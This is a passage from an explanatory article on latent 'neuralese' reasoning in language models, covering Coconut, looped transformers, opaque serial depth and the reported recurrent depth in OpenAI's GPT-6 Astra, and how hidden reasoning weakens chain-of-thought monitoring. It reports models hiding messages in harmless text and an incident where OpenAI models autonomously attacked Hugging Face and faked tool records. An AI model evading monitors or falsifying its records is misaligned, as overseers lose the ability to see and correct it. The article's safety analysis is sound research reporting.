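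Text is also easy to share. A model can save it in a file, search it months later, pass it to a calculator or send it to another company's model. Only the model that computed a hidden state, or one trained to read it, can use it. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical partial workaround, in which AI agents store long-term memories as bundles of vectors and share them within a company. That could work well between copies of one model. But an AI system still has to produce emails, reports and code for everyone else, and *13 Arguments* notes that a model thinking in very unfamiliar concepts would have to spend effort translating them.

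A reader of that post adds that a model can go back over a written chain of reasoning, find the mistake and learn from a corrected version. The post's author agrees this is useful, but expects that models reasoning in hidden states could eventually learn to examine their reasoning too.

### AI 2027 sets a date

*AI 2027* turned the argument about information into a forecast for March 2027. In its story, thousands of copies of Agent-2, a model built by the fictional American company OpenBrain, are doing AI research that month, and one of their breakthroughs is "neuralese recurrence and memory". The new system, Agent-3, passes its hidden states back to its early layers, so it can reason for longer without writing its thoughts down. OpenBrain's researchers can no longer simply read what it is thinking, so they have to ask it for a summary or try to decode the hidden states with limited tools.

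AI 2027 explains the date in a technical note. As of April 2025, it reports no known use of the idea in any leading company's best models, and guesses that the gain was too small to justify the less efficient training. It forecasts that the tradeoff will look much better by April 2027, because researchers will have found better techniques and a larger share of training will come after pretraining, where the inefficiency matters less.

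Neither reason supports predicting a particular month for the change. The thousandfold figure doesn't either, because it measures how much more information a model could pass on, not how much better it would reason. AI 2027 describes its own forecasts as much less well grounded after 2026, and says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster.

They also accept that neuralese may not arrive. Models might instead learn to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to follow. Or developers might train chains of thought to look nice, and models would learn to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking text. The authors think the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

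Aschenbrenner expected AI to stop reasoning in readable text at the end of the intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, this happens near the beginning and helps to create the first superhuman programmer. By the time OpenBrain hands most of its research to AI, it can no longer read that AI's reasoning.

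## Models built to reason in internal states

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, guessed that leading companies had not adopted neuralese because the gains were too small to justify less efficient training. By then, researchers had begun to measure both the gains and the loss in training efficiency, using two main designs, continuous thoughts and recurrent depth.

### Coconut

The first design is close to what Aschenbrenner described. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model receives a question as ordinary tokens, followed by a marker that switches it into latent mode. In this mode, it produces continuous thoughts by feeding its last hidden state back in instead of writing a token. After a fixed number of these thoughts, a second marker switches the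 model back to text, and it writes any remaining steps and the answer.

Such a model is hard to train because nobody has good continuous thoughts for it to imitate. Hao and colleagues therefore started from written solutions and replaced the steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time. For a mathematics problem with a three-step solution, the model first learns to write all three steps and the answer. Then two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the rest. Next, four thoughts replace the first two steps, and finally six replace all three. At every stage, training scores only the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced as long as it helps the model predict what comes next.

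The researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and ProntoQA contains simple logical deductions. ProsQA, which they designed, requires finding a route through a web of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", with many dead ends. The table shows the accuracy on each set, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Each continuous thought counts as one token.

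| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's training stages, without the thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Coconut easily beat written reasoning on ProsQA while using less than a third of the tokens. In *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, an article from the university-based AI institute TRAILS, Hao says this is because a model reasoning in hidden states can stay uncertain about several options and commit only when it answers.

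The third row of the table is evidence against that explanation. A model trained in the same stages, but without continuous thoughts to replace the missing steps, did almost as well as Coconut on ProsQA and equally well on ProntoQA. Most of Coconut's advantage on the logic problems therefore came from the gradual removal of written steps, which taught the model to find the answer in its ordinary layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues later found, similarly, that deleting continuous thoughts from trained models barely reduced accuracy.

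The continuous thoughts made a clear difference only in mathematics, where they raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%. That is also where Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning, though it used a third as many tokens. When Hao and colleagues trained other models to skip written steps without replacing them, those models lost accuracy faster. Continuous thoughts were therefore the better choice for a model with a tight limit on tokens.

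Coconut also depended on written reasoning during training. A version trained from the start with continuous thoughts and no written steps scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than a model that answered immediately.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) later tested Coconut and concluded, in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, that its continuous thoughts are mostly placeholders. Disturbing these thoughts barely changed the output, whereas disturbing written steps had a much larger effect. On two question-answering benchmarks, Coconut models also relied on accidental patterns in the data that gave the answer away.

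A successor called CODI gives the hidden states more guidance. One copy of the model acts as a teacher and writes out its reasoning, while a second copy learns to give the right answer with hidden states that match the teacher's at chosen points. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the method and rebuilds both Coconut and CODI on models with up to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest of these models is about thirty times the size of the GPT-2 model usually used for such work, but still small.

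### Looping a block of layers

The second design, recurrent depth, has scaled much further. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model called Huginn with eight layers in three groups. Two opening layers (P) turn the text into hidden states, four middle layers (R) run in a loop, and two closing layers (C) produce the next token:

e = P(text so far)

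s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

probabilities for the next token = C(sᵣ)

Each loop receives the previous loop's result and a fresh copy of e, so the question stays available throughout. The first loop starts from random numbers, which encourages the model to reach the same result whatever the starting values. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

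Huginn learned by predicting ordinary text and needed no worked solutions. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging about 32, so that users could choose the number later. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, using up to 4,096 processors of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Because of the loops, training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

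More loops helped Huginn a lot on hard problems. It solved none of the GSM8k problems with one loop and 35% or 42% with 32, depending on how strictly Geiping and colleagues marked the format of the answers. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports Huginn's scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage: 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Going from 16 loops to 32 raised the score by half a point and cut the speed from 380 tokens a second to 201.

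Huginn benefits from more loops when it has more material to work through. On a set of hard science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, after about 20 when also given one solved example, and after about 32 when given 25 to 50 examples.

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found that the gains from extra loops shrink exponentially as performance approaches a limit. In one of their small models, increasing the loops from one to four lowered the prediction error from 3.28 to 2.97, but increasing them to eight lowered it only to 2.95. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of adding loops after training as unreliable. A looped model can't keep improving just by running more loops, the way o1 improved by writing more.

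Huginn also wrote out its steps in the GSM8k test, so the loops added to its written reasoning and did not replace it. The same is true of the strongest looped models since.

One of these is Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times Huginn's total. Ouro runs all its layers up to four times for each token. After each run, a small added component estimates whether another is worthwhile, so easy tokens can take fewer runs.

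The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro beat Qwen3-8B, a model three times its size, on several reasoning benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 90.9% against 62.3%. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were better at combining facts, so the looping seems to have helped Ouro use facts rather than store more of them.

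This doesn't show that looping is more efficient. With four loops, a model with 2.6 billion parameters uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion. But Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, so by a rough count Ouro needed about a third as much training computation as Qwen3-8B. The two models also trained on different data, which could account for much of the gap in either direction.

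Zhu, Wang and colleagues then trained Ouro on 8.3 million more examples, mostly of written mathematical reasoning and code, to make a reasoning model. The resulting model scored 64.7% on the 2024 AIME exam, between Qwen3-4B (61.3%) and Qwen3-8B (73.0%).

### Comparisons at equal compute

A looped model uses more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, so it should perform better. The harder test is whether it outperforms a model that uses the same amount of computation in another way, such as by having more layers.

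Le and colleagues report an experiment with two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One looped through 12 layers twice, and the other ran 24 different layers once. The looped model averaged 34.3% on mathematics problems, compared with 29.3% for the 24-layer model, but it was worse at predicting text. Using fewer layers and more repeats gave mixed results. Running eight layers three times scored 0.9 points below the 24-layer model, running six layers four times scored 0.5 points above it, and running four layers six times scored 4.5 points below it.

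Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to put a number on the loss. All of them ran 20 layers per token. Some used 20 different layers, while others ran a block of eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times, between two opening and two closing layers. The results fitted a simple rule, in which r is the number of loops:

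effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

The exponent would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if repeating it were useless. At 0.46, a block run four times is equivalent to 1.9 blocks but takes as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. The gap between looped and ordinary models was the same size in a check that used about 20 times the computation of the largest run in the main experiment.

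Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta (2026) reached a similar result with more designs in *How to Loop Your Transformer*. They trained models with up to a billion parameters and up to 32 loops. As they added loops, the gains eventually levelled off or reversed, or training became unstable. Giving each loop its own small set of adjustments helped, but an ordinary model with twice as many layers still did better for similar computation. Looping did save computation in one situation, when a small model had already seen so much text that more text taught it little. Two loops on half the text then worked better than one loop on all of it.

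The most favourable results come from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Adding experts gives a model more parameters with little extra computation per token. A developer can therefore make the model narrower to offset the extra computation from a loop, then add experts to replace the lost parameters.

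*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, tests this trade. In one comparison, the ordinary model has 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice and has hidden states of 1,056 numbers and 288 experts per layer. The two are within a few per cent of each other in computation, parameters and the memory they need for earlier tokens.

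The looped models outperformed non-looped models at every size up to 54 billion parameters, of which about 1.6 billion are active for any one token. They reached the same prediction error with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation, and the reduction grew with the training budget. They also did better on benchmarks than their prediction error would suggest. Two loops worked better than three or four because each extra loop requires a narrower model.

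Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, also settled on two loops. Their 20-billion-parameter model, Loopie, overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion tokens of training and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Loopie did about 42% more arithmetic per token but matched the other model's training time on the same hardware. It stored fewer layers' results during training, which freed memory for each chip to process larger batches. This saves money for anyone who pays for chips by the hour, but it does not reduce computation.

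Like Ouro, the finished Loopie is a reasoning model that writes out its thoughts, and Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning partly to make them reliable.

### What recurrence costs

Text has a great advantage in training because all of it is known in advance. A model learning from a 10,000-token solution can process all 10,000 positions at once. With continuous thoughts, the model must compute each one before it can start the next, so Coconut needs seven sequential passes to train on a problem with six thoughts, and would need 10,001 for 10,000 thoughts.

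The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its written attempts one token at a time anyway. The model can still process a finished attempt all at once when learning from it.

Looped transformers mostly avoid this problem. Each loop processes every position in the text at once, so a model with four loops takes four rounds whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) applies the same idea to continuous thoughts, refining a fixed set of them together instead of producing them one after another. Le and colleagues report that LLoCoT, a model of this type, took 11.5 seconds in a test on coding problems, compared with 15.2 seconds for a model that wrote out its reasoning. LLoCoT used nearly twice the memory and more computation, and the two models' answers may have differed in quality.

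When a looped model generates text, it has to finish every loop for one token before it can start on the next. The parallel loop transformer avoids this by giving each loop after the first the previous token's result from the preceding loop. That result is already available, so all the loops can run at the same time. In Ekbote and colleagues' tests, the original version of this parallel design lost much of the benefit of looping, but changing how the model combines the previous token's result with the current token restored it.

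Looping also makes training less stable. Training traces the model's error backwards through every step that contributed to it, and each loop can enlarge or shrink this error signal. Over 32 loops, growth of 10% per loop makes the signal 21 times as large, while shrinkage of 10% per loop leaves about 3% of it.

Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before the one that produced Huginn. In the first, the hidden states became nearly identical for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the output of the previous loop, so 32 loops did no better than one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in its error and cut the number to four.

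Prairie and colleagues traced much of the instability to the part of the model that carries the hidden state from one loop to the next. In simplified form, it computes

next state = A × current state + B × input + the output of the layers

If A can enlarge the state, the state may grow without limit over many loops. The model Parcae restricts A so that it always shrinks the state. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while an earlier looped design without special safeguards succeeded only at the lowest.

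Tracing errors back through every loop takes a lot of memory too, so Huginn's training traced them through only the last eight. Schwethelm and colleagues found that this common shortcut lowers the exponent in their rule from 0.46 to 0.38, so each loop contributes less, even though the model's overall prediction error falls. Letting several streams of hidden states run side by side between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, the best value they measured but well short of 1.

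Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training a model like Coconut. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the 16 attempts at each question differed because the model picked its tokens partly at random, and training then made the tokens in successful attempts more likely. A continuous thought involves no random choice, so 16 attempts at a question would all begin with the same hidden reasoning, and there would be no probability to raise. Training can still reward the answer's tokens and adjust the thoughts that led to them, but it can't compare different lines of hidden reasoning and reinforce the ones that worked. Adding random noise to the thoughts might make that possible, if the noise doesn't spoil the calculation.

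Looped models still sample a token after each set of loops, so the usual methods apply, but they didn't work well at first. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried two versions on Ouro, and neither improved it significantly. The standard software for generating attempts quickly is designed for models in which every token takes the same path, but some tokens can leave Ouro's loop early. Fixing the number of loops at four solved that problem, but accuracy still didn't rise, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after their earlier training.

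*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) had more success by rewarding Ouro's predictions after every loop instead of only the last. With answers limited to 2,048 tokens, Ouro scored 86.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% with the usual method. On the 2026 AIME exam, it scored 26.7%, compared with 3.3% for a conventionally trained Qwen3-4B, but it used substantially more computation per token. *LoopRPT* (2026) rewards a looped model at an earlier stage, for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text.

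Newer methods have made looped models more stable, faster at generating text and easier to train with rewards. They have helped much less with models that replace a long written chain with a long chain of continuous thoughts, which still have to be trained one thought at a time.

### Reading the hidden steps

Researchers can already decode some of the reasoning that small models do in internal states, although Aschenbrenner expected such reasoning to be completely uninterpretable. The simplest way is to pass a hidden state through the part of the model that normally chooses a token and see which tokens score highest. When Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut's first continuous thought on a mathematics problem, they got intermediate values from the calculation.

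The researchers also interrupted Coconut partway through ProsQA problems and made it continue in text. In one case, the most likely next step after one thought had a probability of only 33%. After two thoughts, a step on a different branch had a probability of 87%, so the first thought had evidently kept more than one branch open.

The same technique suits looped models. Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every loop, so a reader can watch the prediction change from one loop to the next. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracks eight looped models loop by loop, using only their own outputs and no extra training. But these predictions don't explain how the model arrived at them.

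Other patterns in Huginn's hidden states are harder to put into words. Geiping and colleagues plotted the states and found that they moved in orbits when a question involved numbers. The states for a question's key words took longest to settle.

Developers can design models so that their hidden steps are easier to decode. RELAY, a method that Le and colleagues describe, trains each loop to predict the matching step of a written solution. This requires written solutions and removes some of the freedom that is supposed to make hidden states better than text. The model might also stop following the written steps after further training with rewards.

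Researchers have done all of this decoding on small models, and mostly on problems where they know the right intermediate steps. If Zhang and colleagues are right that Coconut's thoughts are mostly placeholders, a value decoded from one of them may not be the value the model uses.

### How much more efficient?

Looping helps get more out of a model that has to fit in limited memory. It does much less to save training computation, with results ranging from a clear loss in Schwethelm and colleagues' models to an 18% saving in *SMELT*. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms make computation about three times as productive each year. At that pace, an 18% saving equals about two months of progress. That could still be valuable to a company that spends billions on training, but it falls far short of the "much better" way of thinking that he expected.

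The designs that perform best at equal compute add very little hidden reasoning. Loopie passes each token through 54 layers, only six more than the ordinary model it outperformed. *SMELT*'s models run one and a half times as many layers as the models they were compared with. Neither comes close to the hundreds of unwritten steps that would make a chain of thought unnecessary. Huginn runs 132 layers but has not shown an advantage at equal compute.

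These experiments don't settle what would happen at the frontier. The largest training run in *SMELT* used about 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. For a training run of 10²² operations, *SMELT* projects a saving of 20% to 24%, but for two of the three types of model tested, the uncertainty range is zero to about 50%. According to the paper, predictions for 10²⁵ operations would need training runs of that size.

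The experiments also provide little evidence about long reasoning. The case for neuralese is strongest for a model that learns mostly from rewards and works on a problem for hours, since it would gain most from a richer memory and depend least on human text. Researchers have tested continuous thoughts mainly on problems with a few steps, and no one has published an experiment comparing them with written reasoning after reinforcement learning at the scale leading companies use.

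Those companies may know more than they have published. *The Information* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

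## Recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the company had used recurrent depth in the model. If the report is right, OpenAI has moved some of its best model's reasoning into hidden states for the reason Aschenbrenner expected, efficiency. How far this supports his forecast depends on how much reasoning Astra can do before it has to generate text.

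### The report and OpenAI's reply

An unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development" told *The Information* that recurrent depth had improved Astra's performance, but that Astra and other models like it would reveal less of their thinking. According to the article, this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and across the industry were more concerned that other developers would adopt the technique and take it much further.

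Hashim explains that recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it lets developers get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, adds that the technique can reduce the computing power each prompt requires, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models. Looping by itself saves no computation, so any reduction has to come from something else, such as a narrower model or fewer written tokens.

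OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X about four hours after the story appeared. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps all the operations in a model and shows which ones need the results of others. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another.

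As Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki co-authored a 2025 position paper with Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, asking developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

Other OpenAI researchers denied that Astra uses neuralese. Micah Carroll called that belief false, and Tomek Korbak wrote that it would be one of the darkest days in AI if a leading company trained a recurrent model at the largest scale, and that "this day is not today". Read literally, Korbak's statement contradicts *The Information*'s report, because a looped transformer is recurrent in its layers. But he may have meant only models that carry hidden states from one token to the next. Kahn reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which implies that it used some looping.

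In his reply, Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses recurrent depth. He also did not say how many times Astra runs its layers, whether it repeats all of them or only a block, or whether harder questions get more loops. When Hashim's publication, *Transformer*, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

Kahn writes that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture. But in the post, Pachocki promised only to explain why monitoring was getting harder, and he said the reasons did not depend on architecture. He published that explanation on 6 September in his essay *An Alien Mind*. Three days later, Raschka (2026) was still discussing "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

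OpenAI acknowledged at Astra's release that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reports that Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". According to Sify, Raschka also thinks the link between looping and hidden reasoning is much weaker than some headlines suggested.

### Opaque serial depth

Pachocki's figure resembles opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed in March 2026. It is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can read. In an ordinary language model, each token is such a step, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

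Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth in basic operations, because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. Each operation uses at most two numbers, and independent operations can happen at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, since the model can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes about log2(n) steps.

Because of the logarithm, longer text and wider hidden states barely increase a model's depth. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662 at its maximum text length, and doubling the text would add only 20 steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 4,490. These are upper limits because a shorter calculation might produce the same output.

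The measure depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging a step either by testing whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at how training shaped it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second idea into a working rule. Redwood Research, the safety organisation where they did the work, published a first version nine days after the Astra story.

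Under their rule, a token counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer hasn't expanded the model's output with continuous thoughts or invented tokens that have no human meaning.
- The developer hasn't retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else, such as its own hidden states.

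This rule is deliberately lenient. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, because Sheffield and colleagues want developers to be able to calculate a planned model's depth before training it. They also limit the number of operations to 10²⁶. Without a limit, a giant table of answers to every possible input would make any calculation look shallow.

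Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a pass, but it doesn't measure how well the model uses them. Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformers, for example, learned to multiply without getting deeper. A model can therefore learn to do more of its reasoning without writing it out while its opaque serial depth stays the same.

### What a factor of two allows

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

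depth ≈ L × (4 × log2(d) + log2(S) + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in the hidden state, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. The first term in the brackets covers four large sums that each layer computes one after another. The second covers the sum over earlier tokens in attention, and the 17 covers smaller operations.

Take a model with 100 layers, hidden states of 10,000 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens. Each layer takes 4 × 14 + 17 + 17 = 90 steps, so a forward pass has a depth of 9,000. To compare designs, Redwood Research multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of times the model runs it without producing readable text:

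| Design | Layers run between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 100 | 9,000 |
| 50 layers, run twice | 100 | 9,000 |
| 100 layers, run twice | 200 | 18,000 |
| 100 layers, with 1,000 continuous thoughts | 100,000 | 9,000,000 |

The last figure has no fixed limit, because it would rise each time the model fed its hidden state back in. With 10,000 continuous thoughts, it would be 90 million.

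Suppose the ordinary 100-layer model solves a hard problem by writing 10,000 tokens, each of which depends on the one before. The whole calculation is 90 million steps deep, with a readable token every 9,000 steps. A model that runs its layers twice can go 18,000 steps between tokens. Even if it used the extra depth perfectly, it would still have to write 5,000 tokens. A model using continuous thoughts could do the whole calculation without writing any reasoning.

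Doubling the depth is therefore still far short of neuralese, but it matters more on short problems. If a calculation needs 150 layers, the ordinary model has to write down an intermediate result, which a monitor can read. The looped model can finish the calculation in one pass without writing one down.

Pachocki's figure is also compatible with no increase, since "within a factor of two" covers anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double it. In an example from Sheffield and colleagues, 120 layers are replaced with 60 layers run twice. If OpenAI did this, the new model would be about as deep as the old one, and *The Information* could be right about the loops even though the loops added no hidden reasoning.

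GPT-4 dates from 2023, however, so comparing Astra with it may understate the recent increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. That would be a large jump, because they estimate that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth in depth. They say the extra depth may have contributed significantly to Astra's lower monitorability, but that the cause is unclear.

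Outsiders can't check the figure either, because Pachocki gave it relative to GPT-4, whose design is also secret. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret design report its depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public.

It is also unclear whether he measured one token or a whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, only the text can carry results from late layers back to early ones. A looped transformer can carry them back without the text if it saves memory by letting later loops overwrite the stored results of earlier ones. If it runs ten loops but has room for only five results, the sixth loop's result replaces the first loop's, and the first loop at the next token can then read it. The hidden calculation therefore gets longer with every token, whatever text the model writes.

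Geiping and colleagues pointed out that sharing memory in this way made Huginn's computation deeper than its number of loops. Pachocki's figure rules this out for Astra if he measured the longest unreadable path through a whole answer, as opaque serial depth requires, but not if he measured only a single token.

### Whether developers will add more loops

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from the article that Astra's hidden reasoning was limited and that it still relied on its chain of thought. He was most concerned that developers might, as a natural next step, scale up the hidden reasoning until models reasoned almost entirely in internal states.

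Greenblatt's main example was a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He took part in an outside investigation, which he says relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. The models had faked some records of the software tools they used. Greenblatt argues that models capable of long hidden reasoning could have built such fakes into an elaborate false account without revealing the plan in their written reasoning.

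Xuan, another researcher, thought people were reacting too strongly, since a looped transformer still writes a chain of thought and a few extra loops have much the same effect as a few extra layers. Xuan would have been more worried if Astra did around 100 passes' worth of computation before each token, but thought this unlikely because such a model would be hard to train. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took a position between the two. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought a slide towards a large number of loops would be very bad.

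Comparing loops to extra layers is sound for a single model, since both count equally toward opaque serial depth. The comparison is less reassuring about future models, because a developer can add loops without adding parameters, and in some designs even after training. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI would have the option to "massively increase the recurrence" if it pushed the technique further.

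The published experiments on smaller models suggest that OpenAI would gain little by doing so, since the looped models that performed best for a similar amount of training compute used only two loops. Running all of a model's layers twenty times instead of twice would also take about ten times as much compute per token. Many loops might still be worthwhile at a larger scale, but these experiments don't suggest that competition would push developers from two loops to a hundred.

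A model could get to neuralese more directly by passing hidden states from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues are particularly concerned about the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design that carries a hidden state forward alongside the text. A model with this design can still write ordinary words, but its reasoning doesn't have to go through them, so the hidden calculation can continue for the entire length of the text. Adding loops alone doesn't turn a looped transformer into a full-bandwidth one.

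Astra could still make a shift away from readable reasoning more likely by making hidden reasoning acceptable. Several experts told Kahn that this was their main fear. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it, and weren't necessarily worried about monitoring Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Looping doesn't make the text illegible, so whether Astra crosses Aschenbrenner's suggested red line depends on how much of the reasoning is missing from the text.

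Pachocki's figure changed some critics' minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, first called the report "very bad if true". He had expected much of the evidence of any misalignment in AI systems to come from their chains of thought, and feared losing it. He also took the report as a sign that events were moving faster than in *AI 2027*, where neuralese arrives in March 2027. After Pachocki's reply, Larsen wrote that the architecture was "less bad than I assumed" and seemed to add only a little opaque serial depth. He still thought it very important that companies go no further until they had much better tools for aligning and understanding models.

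Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low "for now", but still found the direction worrying and warned that other companies might go further. According to Hashim, some critics object to any step, however small, that weakens monitoring, because they want a norm against ever trading monitoring for performance.

The revisions were reasonable, because the first reactions assumed far more hidden reasoning than Pachocki's figure allows. But the revisions rely on a single sentence from OpenAI itself. If that sentence is accurate, Astra is weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast. It may show a developer adopting hidden-state reasoning for efficiency, but so little of it that long calculations still depend on text. And if OpenAI did limit the loops to keep the reasoning readable, efficiency wasn't its only consideration in the design.

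### Other developers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the designs of their best models secret, and Sheffield and colleagues say they don't know how deep these closed models are. Among open models that write out their reasoning, they found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. If they are right, a closed model could use a few loops but not long chains of continuous thoughts.

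The open Chinese models are easier to examine, and two of them have much greater depth per layer than ordinary transformers. One is Kimi-K3, whose Gated DeltaNets carry a hidden running memory from token to token. In the worst case, a memory like this adds a step for every token, so over a text of 100,000 tokens the model could do a hidden calculation at least 100,000 steps long. But a DeltaNet's memory updates are simple enough that a computer can combine many of them in parallel, much as it can add numbers in pairs. Redwood Research therefore classes the increase in depth as moderate, though Sheffield and colleagues still find it "somewhat concerning".

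The other is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sheffield and colleagues blame its high figure on a flaw in their definition, which counts some very long but tiny calculations as substantial reasoning.

Google has gone further with DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model. Such models start with a rough or blank passage and refine all of it at once over several rounds. If only tokens pass between rounds, a diffusion model's opaque serial depth is about that of an ordinary model, although the half-finished text may be hard to follow. DiffusionGemma also passes hidden states between rounds, so its opaque serial depth grows with the number of rounds.

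Researchers at Google DeepMind report that they can often work out what those hidden states represent. Redwood Research welcomes the work but expects such methods to become less effective as models grow, and doubts that they can fully replace reading a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and two colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, suggest that developers "may want to avoid recurrent architectures" to keep reasoning readable, but their suggestion does not commit the company.

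## Written reasoning that drifts away from plain English

Even without a recurrent architecture, a model's reasoning can become unreadable if its written chain of thought drifts away from plain English. Aschenbrenner said only that this may happen, but others expected it and thought it would make models better. *o1 is a bad idea* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said you can tell reinforcement learning is done properly "when the models cease to speak English" in their chains of thought. A commenter there predicted that chains of thought would evolve into a "special hyperoptimized lingo" that would be more capable than ordinary written reasoning but less safe.

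Andresen compares the process to change in human languages. Speakers constantly shorten words and give them new meanings, but a change survives only if listeners can still follow it. Even so, English has changed so much in a thousand years that modern readers can't understand Old English. A chain of thought doesn't have to stay clear to listeners, because only the model's own later passes need to use it.

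This argument claims both that nothing keeps the text in plain English and that models gain something by drifting away from it. If only the first claim is true, developers could stop the drift without making the models much worse.

### DeepSeek's mixed languages

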